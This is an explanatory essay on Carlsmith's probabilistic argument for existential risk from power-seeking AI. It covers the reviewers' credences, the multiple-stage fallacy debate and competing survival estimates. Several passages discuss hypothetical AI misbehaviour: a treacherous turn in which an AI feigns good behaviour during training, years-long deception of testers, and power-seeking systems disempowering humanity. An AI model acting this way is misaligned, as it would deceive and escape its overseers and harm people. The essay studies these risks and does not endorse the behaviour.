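Because the wording is vague, two people who expect the same things to happen could still give different credences for alignment difficulty if they disagree about what counts as "much harder".

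As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises. He gave 65% to feasibility, as before. He gave 35% to alignment difficulty, down from 40%, because the premise no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. He gave 20% to the claim that practically misaligned systems will then disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, which he also rounded to about 5%.

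The two estimates are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six of the original premises are true, these three are too, so the shorter argument should give at least 5.1%. That would require raising the 20% to about 23%. Carlsmith regards differences this small as noise. The check would be stronger if someone had done it without knowing the longer argument's result. Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he thinks the exercise does little to remove the biases.

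### What the reviewers thought

Carlsmith published the credences of twelve reviewers alongside his own. The figures below are percentages, and the total is each reviewer's stated probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
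| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
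| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| *Carlsmith (April 2021)* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 (with the next two) | – | – | over 77 |

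Soares used the three-premise version, so his second 95% covers the premises from high-impact failures through catastrophe. The anonymous computer scientist may have misunderstood the catastrophe premise. An academic economist also reviewed the report but kept the review private.

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is about 3%, but the high totals from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares raise the average to about 17%. Neither figure measures what experts in general believe, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also applied his own numbers to the argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2021). He got 3%, and later about 4%.

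Thorstad's total is very low almost entirely because of his credences for two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose control permanently. If he had given each premise 40%, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other credences, his total would have been about 0.7%, which is higher than Garfinkel's.

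Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, but they reached it for different reasons, as their separate credences show. Wallace, a philosopher, thought it unlikely that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but he was pessimistic about what would happen if they could. The engineer was nearly sure that APS systems would be feasible and expected alignment to be difficult, but thought that people would learn from early failures before anything did a trillion dollars of damage. If both learned that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and kept their other credences, the engineer's estimate would rise only to about 2.5%. Wallace's would rise to about 17%, if we treat the catastrophe premise as certain because he gave no number for it. That is about twice what Carlsmith's credences imply under the same assumption of feasibility, even though Wallace's total is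 less than half of Carlsmith's.

### Kokotajlo and Garfinkel compared

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, each gave all six credences. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, so one product is about 108 times the other. We can find out where this gap comes from by dividing Kokotajlo's credence in each premise by Garfinkel's:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio |
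|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 77% | 30% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 |

The ratios between the two reviewers' credences in the six premises multiply to about 108. Apart from alignment difficulty, no premise has a ratio above 3.2, and the reviewers hardly disagree about incentives. The large gap between their overall estimates comes mostly from several ordinary disagreements in the same direction.

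The premise that alignment is difficult contributes the most to the gap between Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's estimates. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power. He was also sceptical of the instrumental convergence hypothesis as Carlsmith had stated it, and wary of the argument's reliance on AI systems having "objectives". Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult. If Garfinkel had used Kokotajlo's 75% for this premise alone, the product of his credences would have risen from 0.4% to 2%.

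But Kokotajlo and Garfinkel may be harder to bring together on disempowerment than on alignment difficulty. Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment means odds of 19 to 1 in favour. He thought that humanity would almost certainly lose control once AI systems had done such enormous damage. Garfinkel's 30% means odds of 7 to 3 against. To move from one view to the other, a person would need evidence strong enough to change the odds by a factor of about 44, compared with 17 for alignment difficulty. The disagreement about disempowerment has less effect on the ratio of their products because a credence of 30% can only rise to 100%, a little more than three times as much.

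Kokotajlo's stated total was 65%, well above the 44% he gets by multiplying his credences. The two figures are consistent because the product is only a lower bound, but the other 21 points must come from futures in which at least one premise is false. He gives 23% to futures in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If we set those aside, about 33 points remain for futures in which APS systems are feasible but a later premise is false, and nearly two-thirds of those futures would have to end in catastrophe to account for the 21 points.

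Some of them might, for example because people could carelessly deploy dangerous systems even if safe ones were no harder to build. But two-thirds is a lot, because the 33 points also include futures in which alignment goes well or people contain the damage. A simpler explanation is that Kokotajlo didn't fully trust the product of his own credences. He raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection to the report, and reviewers could give a total they hadn't calculated from the premises.

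If so, he had two estimates of the same risk, made in different ways, and needed a reason to prefer one of them. He might have set some of the six credences too low, as his objection suggests, or been too pessimistic about the outcome as a whole, and the arithmetic doesn't show which. The other eight reviewers who gave all six credences each stated a total within one percentage point of the product of those credences. They may have estimated the overall risk separately and reached a similar figure, but it seems more likely that most of them just multiplied.

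## The view that multiplying premises understates the risk

Carlsmith worried that his method might make the risk look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't use it at all. In 2016 he criticized the statistician Nate Silver for multiplying the probabilities of six steps to give Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more cautious account of the idea, the method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen.

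Yudkowsky says three errors make the product too small. People give the later steps unconditional credences when they should condition on the earlier steps. They prefer middling credences, even for steps that are nearly certain. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Someone who wants a small number can also shrink the product further by adding steps.

### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a course has six exams, and students have to pass all of them. Half the students have worked hard, and each of these has a 90% chance of passing any particular exam. The other half have barely studied, and each has a 10% chance. Tom is taking the course, and you don't know which kind of student he is. How likely is he to pass the course?

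As far as you know, the student's chance of passing any one exam is 50%. Multiplying that across six exams gives 1.6%. But if 1,000 students take the course, about 266 of the 500 hard workers will pass every exam, and almost certainly none of the others will. The student's chance of passing all six is therefore 26.6%, 17 times as high.

You can also get 26.6% by multiplying Tom's chances of passing each of the six exams, as long as you update them after each pass. If he passes the first exam, the chance that he is a hard worker rises from 50% to 90%, which makes his chance of passing the second 82%. If he passes that too, he is almost certainly a hard worker, and his chance of passing the third is 89%. For each of the last three exams, it is very close to 90%. The 1.6% is too low because it keeps his chance at 50% for every exam, even after he has passed the first five.

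How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of student are. If hard workers had a 70% chance of passing each exam and the others had a 30% chance, Tom's chance of passing any one exam would still be 50%, but his chance of passing all six would be only 5.9%.

In a forecast about AI, the equivalent of hard work would be a fact that makes several premises true together. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that such facts probably exist. In his view, if the future matches the first one or two steps that somebody named in advance, that person probably understood something about what was coming, and we should become much more confident in the remaining steps. Carlsmith agreed in his replies and suggested three possible facts of this kind: AI might improve very suddenly, with one project far ahead of the others; governments and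 companies might be generally incompetent; or Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general".

But Carlsmith didn't think that all the premises were connected. How hard it is to align an AI seems to have little to do with how soon someone will be able to build one. Even so, a forecaster's opinions about the two might be connected. If you had been sure that APS systems were a century away and someone built one next year, you might start to doubt your other opinions about AI, including that alignment would be easy.

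Sometimes one step makes the next less likely. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, people might be frightened into stopping them before they did more. Soares doubted this. He called the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this comparison fairly compelling, but pointed again to the backlash against nuclear power. He thought that if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, the backlash would be extreme.

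Soares accepted that it might be, but he didn't expect to see such a case. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage without also being capable enough to disempower humanity. If he is right, high-impact failures would almost always come with disempowerment, so the credence in disempowerment given such failures should be very high. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising his credence in disempowerment for this reason.

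### Carlsmith's "true conjunctiveness"

Carlsmith's main reply was that some arguments do depend on many separate things. He gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Splitting this prediction into parts and multiplying their probabilities correctly gives a tiny number. He thinks every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that the skill lies in finding it. If several premises share a cause, a good version of the argument makes that cause a separate premise.

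This works for Tom. We could replace the six exams with two premises: that he is a hard worker (50%), and that a hard worker will pass all six exams (53%). Their product is 26.6%, and we no longer need to work out how each exam result should change our opinion of him. But we first have to notice that hard work is what matters, which is much easier in an invented example than in a real one.

Carlsmith tried something similar for AI. He suggested first asking how likely it is that somebody will build artificial general intelligence by 2070, and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what would follow. If you answer 65% and 20%, and by "right" you mean that catastrophe would be almost certain, you get a credence of about 13% in catastrophe, before considering the ways it could happen if they are wrong. But this result depends heavily on the 20%, and you would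 still need to examine their arguments to decide whether that number was sensible.

Soares agreed that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, but thought Carlsmith had misjudged how conjunctive this one is. Carlsmith thought that even a very short version needed at least two claims, that AI will arrive and that we will all die as a result, and he was inclined to think that the minimum was about three. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these claims for different reasons. Carlsmith didn't think that using three premises amounted to adding steps to make the risk look small.

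### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's post also attacked an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had considered paying for cryonics, the freezing of a person's body or brain after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called his page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that reviving him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as doctors reviving his body, but gave that one less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He said he hadn't been looking for an excuse,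 since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before calculating how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He admitted that his first version had mistakenly included so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of ruining the plan, which he had corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it's very hard to imagine several surprising things have happened and then think as you would if they really had.

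A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed why this might still be a problem. On Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful, and that reason would also make many of the later steps more likely to go well. Kaufman could have estimated each probability carefully and still missed this. Checking thirty probabilities against every explanation of this kind would be a huge task.

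Kaufman thinks the method is useful in general. Businesses often estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the share of visitors who complete each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can count how many of the people who reach the payment page go on to pay, so its figure for that step is already conditional on the earlier ones. There is no such data on how often civilizations lose control of their AI systems after a trillion dollars of damage.

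He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of the method failing, too few to judge whether it usually helps. Several commenters disliked the word "fallacy" because it makes it easy to dismiss an estimate just for having stages.

Philosophers of religion have had a similar argument. Alvin Plantinga, in *Why Necessary?*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), asked whether historical evidence could make the central claims of Christianity probable. The case he considered needs several claims, including that God exists, that God would reveal something to us, and that Jesus rose from the dead. Plantinga used credences that he thought were generous, such as 90% for the existence of God, but they multiplied to only about 35%. Richard Swinburne, whose work he was criticizing, replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Swinburne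 says that if you take 90 widgets at random from a set of 100 and they are all red, you can be about 90% sure that the other ten are red, even though this requires an average credence of about 99% at each of ten steps. McGrew (2004), in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, made another objection. According to an online discussion, *Torley Presents Alter's Case Against the Resurrection*, the objection is mainly that new evidence for the later claims also makes it more likely that God exists, so the first credence rises too. Plantinga (2006) responded in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*, and McGrew and McGrew (2006) answered him in *On the historical argument*. Swinburne accepts that once all the evidence is in, adding another claim can't make the whole more probable. Someone who has already considered everything we know about AI is in this position, though a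 new accident might raise their credence in several premises at once.

### Why moderate credences lead to 1 in 2^n

Soares says that if you try to look "reasonably uncertain" about every step, you will end up giving each a credence of around 50%. With n steps, the product will then be about 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected this habit.

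Carlsmith's numbers don't fit this explanation perfectly. If he had simply been drawn towards 50% each time, his three-premise version would have given a result about eight times as high as the longer one. The two results were almost the same, although he already knew the longer argument's result when he chose his credences for the shorter one.

Soares also tested himself. His credences for the three-premise argument multiply to 77%, and he guessed that six premises would give him a lower figure. He quickly assigned the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

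The difference comes from two premises. He gave alignment difficulty 95% in the short argument and 90% in the long one, although he was certain about incentives, so the premise should have been equally likely in both. He also gave 95% to the claim that misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe, but when he split this claim into three parts for the long argument, his credences in them multiplied to 90%. This is a small effect in one person who expected to find it, but it shows how the problem could arise even for somebody willing to use very high numbers.

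Small changes like these matter more when the credences are lower. If Carlsmith had raised each of his first five credences by ten percentage points and left the last unchanged, his estimate would have risen from 5% to 12%. Few people could confidently say that 50% was a worse estimate than 40% for alignment difficulty.

Soares recommends letting the later credences become so high that splitting the argument further would hardly lower the total. This is good advice if the steps share a cause, but it doesn't specify how high the credences should be. Even hard workers fail one exam in ten, so however many exams Tom passes, the credence that he will pass the next one should never exceed 90%. A forecaster who used 99% to avoid the fallacy would be overconfident.

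Soares and Carlsmith disagreed less about the routes the six premises leave out. Soares thought they added something to the risk, mostly through accidental releases. Carlsmith replied that nearly any story in which AI systems take over will include a trillion dollars of damage and people losing control. He could think of exceptions to the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, but he didn't believe these came close to half of the total risk.

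### When survival needs several things to go right

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument in reverse and found a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but this did not reassure Soares. In the reversed version, any one of six things could save us. If you give each a 50% chance, supposing that the earlier ones have failed, you get a 63 in 64 chance of survival. The appendix would therefore repeat any bias in the original.

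He suggested asking what would have to go right. For humanity to survive until 2070, for example, we might need all of these:

1. We have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. Alignment turns out to be pretty easy (75%).
3. AI researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it (60%).

These credences are no more extreme than Carlsmith's, but they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said they weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show how an argument for a high risk could sound as modest as one for a low risk.

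Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he doubted that we would need all three conditions to survive. We might survive with only ten years to prepare, and researchers who weren't very competent might still solve an easy problem. If we had a 30% chance of surviving even when one or more conditions failed, our overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

You can accept the numbers in both arguments. Carlsmith's premises are all true in 5% of futures, and Soares's conditions are all true in 22.5%. If we assume for simplicity that the first group all end in catastrophe and the second all end in survival, neither argument describes the remaining 72.5%. These include futures where AI arrives in ten years but is easy to align, and others where alignment is difficult but people contain the damage. If you count all these futures as survival, the risk is 5%. If you count them all as catastrophe,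 it is 77.5%. The two arguments conflict only if someone treats one of the products as an estimate of the whole risk. A better estimate would have to consider what happens in the 72.5%.

Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, made a related objection. In a strategy board game, players often aim for a position from which they will probably win. Lifland thinks we should likewise ask how we could reach a situation where nobody is going to release an AI that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead people to imagine a particular system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments might build one.

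For example, suppose ten developers can build dangerous systems and each has a 90% chance of never releasing one. If their chances are independent, there is a 35% chance that none ever will. But these developers would read the same research and might obey the same laws, so they would be more likely to succeed or fail together. The true figure would therefore be higher, just as hard work made Tom's true chance higher than 1.6%. Ignoring shared causes can make survival, as well as catastrophe, look less likely than it is.

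Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether we could reach such a state. But he didn't want to estimate the chance of an ideal future, because this would mean forecasting wars, pandemics and many other things his report wasn't about.

Other critics have pointed out that a false premise doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Even if alignment is easy, somebody could use an obedient AI to set up a dictatorship. Or companies that spent a little extra on making their systems safe might lose out to competitors that didn't. Carlsmith deliberately left out cases like the dictatorship, so his figure isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

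### Survival stories

A more detailed attempt to start from survival comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive for the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI (technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it (cultural plateau).
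- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us (alignment).
- Some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but we can reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

We need only one of the four stories to work. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the probabilities that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 10% chance of working, the probability of doom is 66%. It falls to 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Someone who thinks alignment is the most likely to work might give the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which would make the probability of doom 21.6%.

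This is the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's, with four steps to catastrophe instead of six. It isn't what Soares asked for, since survival still doesn't require several things to go right together, but it does change which claims sound speculative. A sceptic who gives any ambitious claim about the future a 10% chance will put the risk at 0.01% when shown four steps that AI would have to take to destroy us, but at 66% when shown these four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues want people who dismiss the risk to say which story they believe and why.

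Cappelen and colleagues think each story has serious problems. A ban, for instance, would have to hold all over the world for thousands of years, while any country that broke it could expect to gain an advantage. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because even small risks add up over such a long time. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, we would need to keep the average risk of disaster below about 1 in 9,500 per year. AI might help us do this, but they expect that new abilities will sometimes appear before we have learned how to control them, and one such period could be enough to cause disaster. So although we need only one story to work, some of them require many things to go right.

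They conclude that the probability of doom is at least 5%. If you think there is an 80% chance that a plateau will save us, you need to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but plenty of people would be that confident. The argument for a risk above 5% depends on how serious you think the problems with alignment and oversight are.

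The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks this method is likely to overstate the risk, because it's easy to overlook ways of surviving. For example, many powerful AI systems, none of them aligned with us, might prevent one another from taking over. You could call this a kind of oversight, but that wouldn't help if you hadn't considered it when you chose your probability for oversight. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, and that we should use both. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, we would know we had made a mistake somewhere.

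Cappelen and colleagues reply that they have only an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. If you want to know whether a friend will come to your party, you can consider whether they might be ill, get a better invitation or lose their babysitter. They might stay away for some other reason, but probably not one you have never thought of. This is a fair point about parties, which are familiar to most of us, but we have much less experience of sharing the world with machines that are cleverer than we are. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes the opposite criticism of the method. He argues that if we have no reason to favour any outcome, the connections between the four stories make doom more likely than it first seems.

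We can't simply combine Carlsmith's 5% with a figure from Cappelen and colleagues to get the range Dung wants, because Carlsmith's estimate covers the years up to 2070 and theirs covers the next few thousand years. Someone could consistently believe that the risk is 5% by 2070 and 60% in the long run.

### How disjunctive arguments can go wrong

Listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too likely, just as multiplying many steps can make it look too unlikely. Suppose someone names six independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and cautiously gives each a 20% chance. The chance of at least one happening is then 74%. If the right figure for each was 5%, the total should have been 26%. Most people would find it hard to say whether 5% or 20% was more reasonable for any single route.

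Shared causes have the opposite effect when there are several routes to catastrophe, making it less likely that at least one occurs. Tom has a 50% chance of passing each of six exams. If the exams were independent, he would have a 98.4% chance of passing at least one. His actual chance is only 73.4%, because he may be one of the students who barely studied, most of whom fail every exam. Similarly, six routes to catastrophe might all depend on AI systems having long-term goals, in which case none of the six could lead to catastrophe if the systems had no such goals.

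People who argue this way often give no numbers. They may say only that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive. This makes the error harder to spot than in Carlsmith's report, where anyone can look at the six credences and change one.

### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

A recent argument between two writers shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. A philosophy blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated that there was a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He described five ways in which we might escape:

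| How we might escape | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| They aren't able to defeat us | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of making all three errors that Yudkowsky identified.

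Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection, and in a passage that Harms quotes, he says that his probabilities are conditional and that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He thinks his stages are less closely connected than those in Trump's candidacy. A candidate who had got through the first three stages would very likely get through the rest, but he thinks that even if we built misaligned agents and had no warning, it would be far from certain that we would all die.

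Harms replied that calling your probabilities conditional doesn't make them so. He particularly objected to a remark that many of the steps were considerably uncertain if we took "the outside view" on each, judging it by general experience instead of by its details. As an example, he imagined splitting the next hundred years of living with superintelligence into single years. Knowing nothing special about 2093, you might give us a 99% chance of surviving it. If you did this for every year, you would conclude that superintelligence had a 63% chance of killing everyone. But if we had already survived until 2093, we would probably have found a fairly stable way of living with it, so our chance of surviving another year should be much higher than 99%.

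The most important connection in Bentham's Bulldog's list is probably the one between ordinary training and better alignment methods. If ordinary training failed, that would suggest alignment is harder than he had thought. His second 70% may already allow for this, but we can't tell without asking him what he was imagining when he chose it. If the 70% doesn't allow for it, and the right figure is 40%, his estimate doubles to 5.2%.

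Harms also challenged some of the numbers directly. Bentham's Bulldog had said that ordinary training might work with enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to give answers they like. Harms argued that this teaches an AI to please people even when they are wrong, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. He later added a note that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the term for similar training methods too, in which case much of this criticism might not apply.

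If Bentham's Bulldog had given ordinary training a 30% chance of working instead of 70%, his total would have been 6%. If he had only changed his estimate that someone would build superintelligence, raising it to certainty, the total would have been 2.9%.

Harms also listed several routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. For instance, people might use an aligned AI to do something terrible, or we might gradually lose our influence as AI systems outcompeted us. Harms acknowledges that Bentham's Bulldog had given the first of these, misuse, a separate probability of 8%, about three times the estimate they were arguing about.

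## The view that multiplying premises overstates the risk

Other critics think Carlsmith's method overstates the risk. They say that people can give a claim substantial credence just because it is on the list, and can overlook that a single premise covers several obstacles to an AI takeover. Some add that readers can't tell from one overall percentage how likely the risk is to be tiny. Others suspect that most people who produce these estimates were already worried about AI.

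### Premises with little behind them

Soares feared that people who want to sound reasonable will give every premise about 50%. This habit can make an estimate too low or too high. Giving 50% to a premise that deserves 100% halves the product, so six such mistakes would make the result 64 times too low. But giving 50% to a single premise that deserves 0.1% makes the result 500 times too high.

Thorstad, whose overall estimate was the lowest of any reviewer's, thinks Carlsmith was too generous to the idea that AI systems will seek power. In his 2023 blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he distinguished the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will actually try to disempower humanity. He considers the first claim almost trivial, since it is true even of toddlers and toads, and argued that Carlsmith mostly defends it but needs the second. He returned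 to the subject in a 2026 paper on attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power.

Unlike a toad, which can't plan a takeover, an APS system can by definition understand what it would gain from one. But understanding this isn't enough to make it attempt one, just as very few adults rob banks even though most know that money is useful and that banks contain a lot of it.

Carlsmith gave reasons to expect that training could leave AI systems with bad objectives. The weaker part of his case is the step from bad objectives to seeking power, which Garfinkel focused on in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would include harmful ways of gaining power, but he didn't see why the systems people actually build would behave like this.

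Garfinkel imagines trainers who punish an AI for anything close to violence and for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The AI gets many lessons about violence, but its training environment has only one fire exit. It learns to avoid violence everywhere, but to avoid only that one door, so in a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits. Its designers didn't want this, so the AI is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power. Carlsmith agreed that an objective like this seemed much less likely to lead to power-seeking, and said he should be clearer about the difference.

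Garfinkel's other example is a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes a huge number of journeys possible, so it is the best choice for almost any goal about where the car should go. But if trainers punish the car whenever it starts its engine, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Adding more speeds would make starting the engine useful for even more goals, but it wouldn't make it any harder to train the car to leave the engine off.

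The car can't plan, and Garfinkel thought planning might make AI much more dangerous. An AI that couldn't plan would have to make many clumsy attempts before it learned to conquer the world, and its trainers would notice. One that could plan could make its mistakes inside a simulation that nobody else can read. Carlsmith was more worried about something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which trainers reward good behaviour from an AI that is waiting for its chance. He admitted this was "a pretty specific kind of story".

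Garfinkel also points out that some failures are much more natural than others. You could make a pair of trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible manufacturer would do this by accident. He thinks it is still an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or a pair of exploding trousers.

He gave alignment difficulty 15%. If Carlsmith had done the same and kept his other credences, his estimate would have fallen from 5.1% to 1.9%. With Thorstad's 0.1%, it would have fallen to about 0.01%. But showing that an argument is weak doesn't justify a credence of 0.1%. That credence needs its own argument, because it means that if people could build APS systems and had strong incentives to do so, alignment would turn out to be difficult in only one case in a thousand. Thorstad seems to accept something like this in his academic work. In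 online comments, he explains that he leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because he doesn't think his arguments give adequate grounds for them.

In a forum post, Garfinkel suggested that people worry most about the existential risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a possible threat to human survival a credence of around 10% when you first hear about it. If these first guesses are about right on average, careful study should eventually rule out nine out of ten such threats. A threat that nobody knows how to study will stay at 10%, and so will end up among the most worrying.

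This could explain why AI ranks so high, but 10% could still be right, because we should expect some of the threats we can't yet analyse to turn out to be real. It does mean that the number mostly reflects our ignorance, so good evidence in either direction should change it a lot.

### Obstacles hidden inside a premise

Carlsmith's single premise about disempowerment requires several things to go wrong. The power-seeking AI systems must defeat the people who try to stop them, avoid being blocked by other AI systems, and keep control permanently.

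In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his answers to the same questionnaire, Aschenbrenner (2021) thinks that Carlsmith underestimated this resistance. He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. For example, he considers China a powerful and very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, but it hasn't taken over the world. A dangerous AI would also face many other AIs, including specialized ones that defend computers against hacking. If it began to cause havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips, or the government could destroy its data centres with missiles.

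Aschenbrenner thought an AI could avoid all this only if it became far more powerful very suddenly, or if it deceived people for years. The deception would have to survive extensive testing and lead rival countries to trust similar systems with their armed forces. He found this implausible, partly because the American and Chinese military AIs would have been built to fight each other.

Suppose we replace disempowerment with four smaller premises:

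1. The systems avoid being stopped early.
2. Other AIs fail to contain them.
3. People fail to cut off their computing power.
4. The systems keep control permanently.

If you give each of these four a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, they multiply to about 6%, and Carlsmith's estimate falls from 5.1% to 0.8%. To get back to his 40% for the whole premise, you would need to give each about 80%.

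If 40% sounds sensible for the whole premise but 80% sounds too high for its parts, your credences are inconsistent. You might have forgotten some of the obstacles when you chose the 40%, or you might be giving the parts moderate credences out of habit, as Yudkowsky would suspect. You can't tell from the arithmetic which mistake you made.

Splitting the premise doesn't contradict Carlsmith's claim that his product is a lower bound on the risk, because the disempowerment premise already covers permanence and scale. But the bound depends on his credences, and Aschenbrenner disputes the 40%.

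Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that competition between AIs protects people only if people can still compete. He imagined a world run by AIs that each want to maximize clicks on a different website. These AIs might keep one another in check while humans had no influence over any of them. He also doubted that we could just order one misaligned AI to fight another, because getting it to fight in a way we would be happy with is close to the problem of aligning it.

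Carlsmith also thought the obstacles might fail together. If nobody knows how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds an APS system will build a misaligned one. This is a shared cause, like Tom's hard work, and it makes high credences in the later steps more reasonable. Training a system also takes much more computing power than running it, and the finished system might buy or steal what it needs. But he found it reassuring that AIs that weren't yet very powerful would probably have to bargain with people and wouldn't necessarily side with one another.

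Aschenbrenner settled on 20% for disempowerment, half of Carlsmith's figure. He also gave just 50% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win. If an AI did take over, he thought, that would suggest its goals weren't so bad. His example is an AI that maximizes economic output and gives too little weight to opera.

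On this view, catastrophe is less likely to follow disempowerment than it seems, since the AIs that people fail to stop may be the ones they didn't much mind. Carlsmith disagreed because he expected that in most of these futures people would want to stop the AIs and be unable to. Combining Aschenbrenner's credences for disempowerment and catastrophe with Carlsmith's for the other premises gives an estimate of about 1.3%.

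Splitting premises up doesn't always make them easier to judge. Garfinkel found it hard to estimate disempowerment separately from the trillion dollars of damage that comes before it. The damage might be a financial crash, a pandemic or a war, and some of these would be much more worrying signs than others. He would have preferred to estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly.

### Froolow's simulations

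Froolow, who has a background in health economics, made a statistical objection in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written in 2022 for an essay contest run by the Future Fund. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, had a central estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Froolow concluded that the best estimate was 1.6%.

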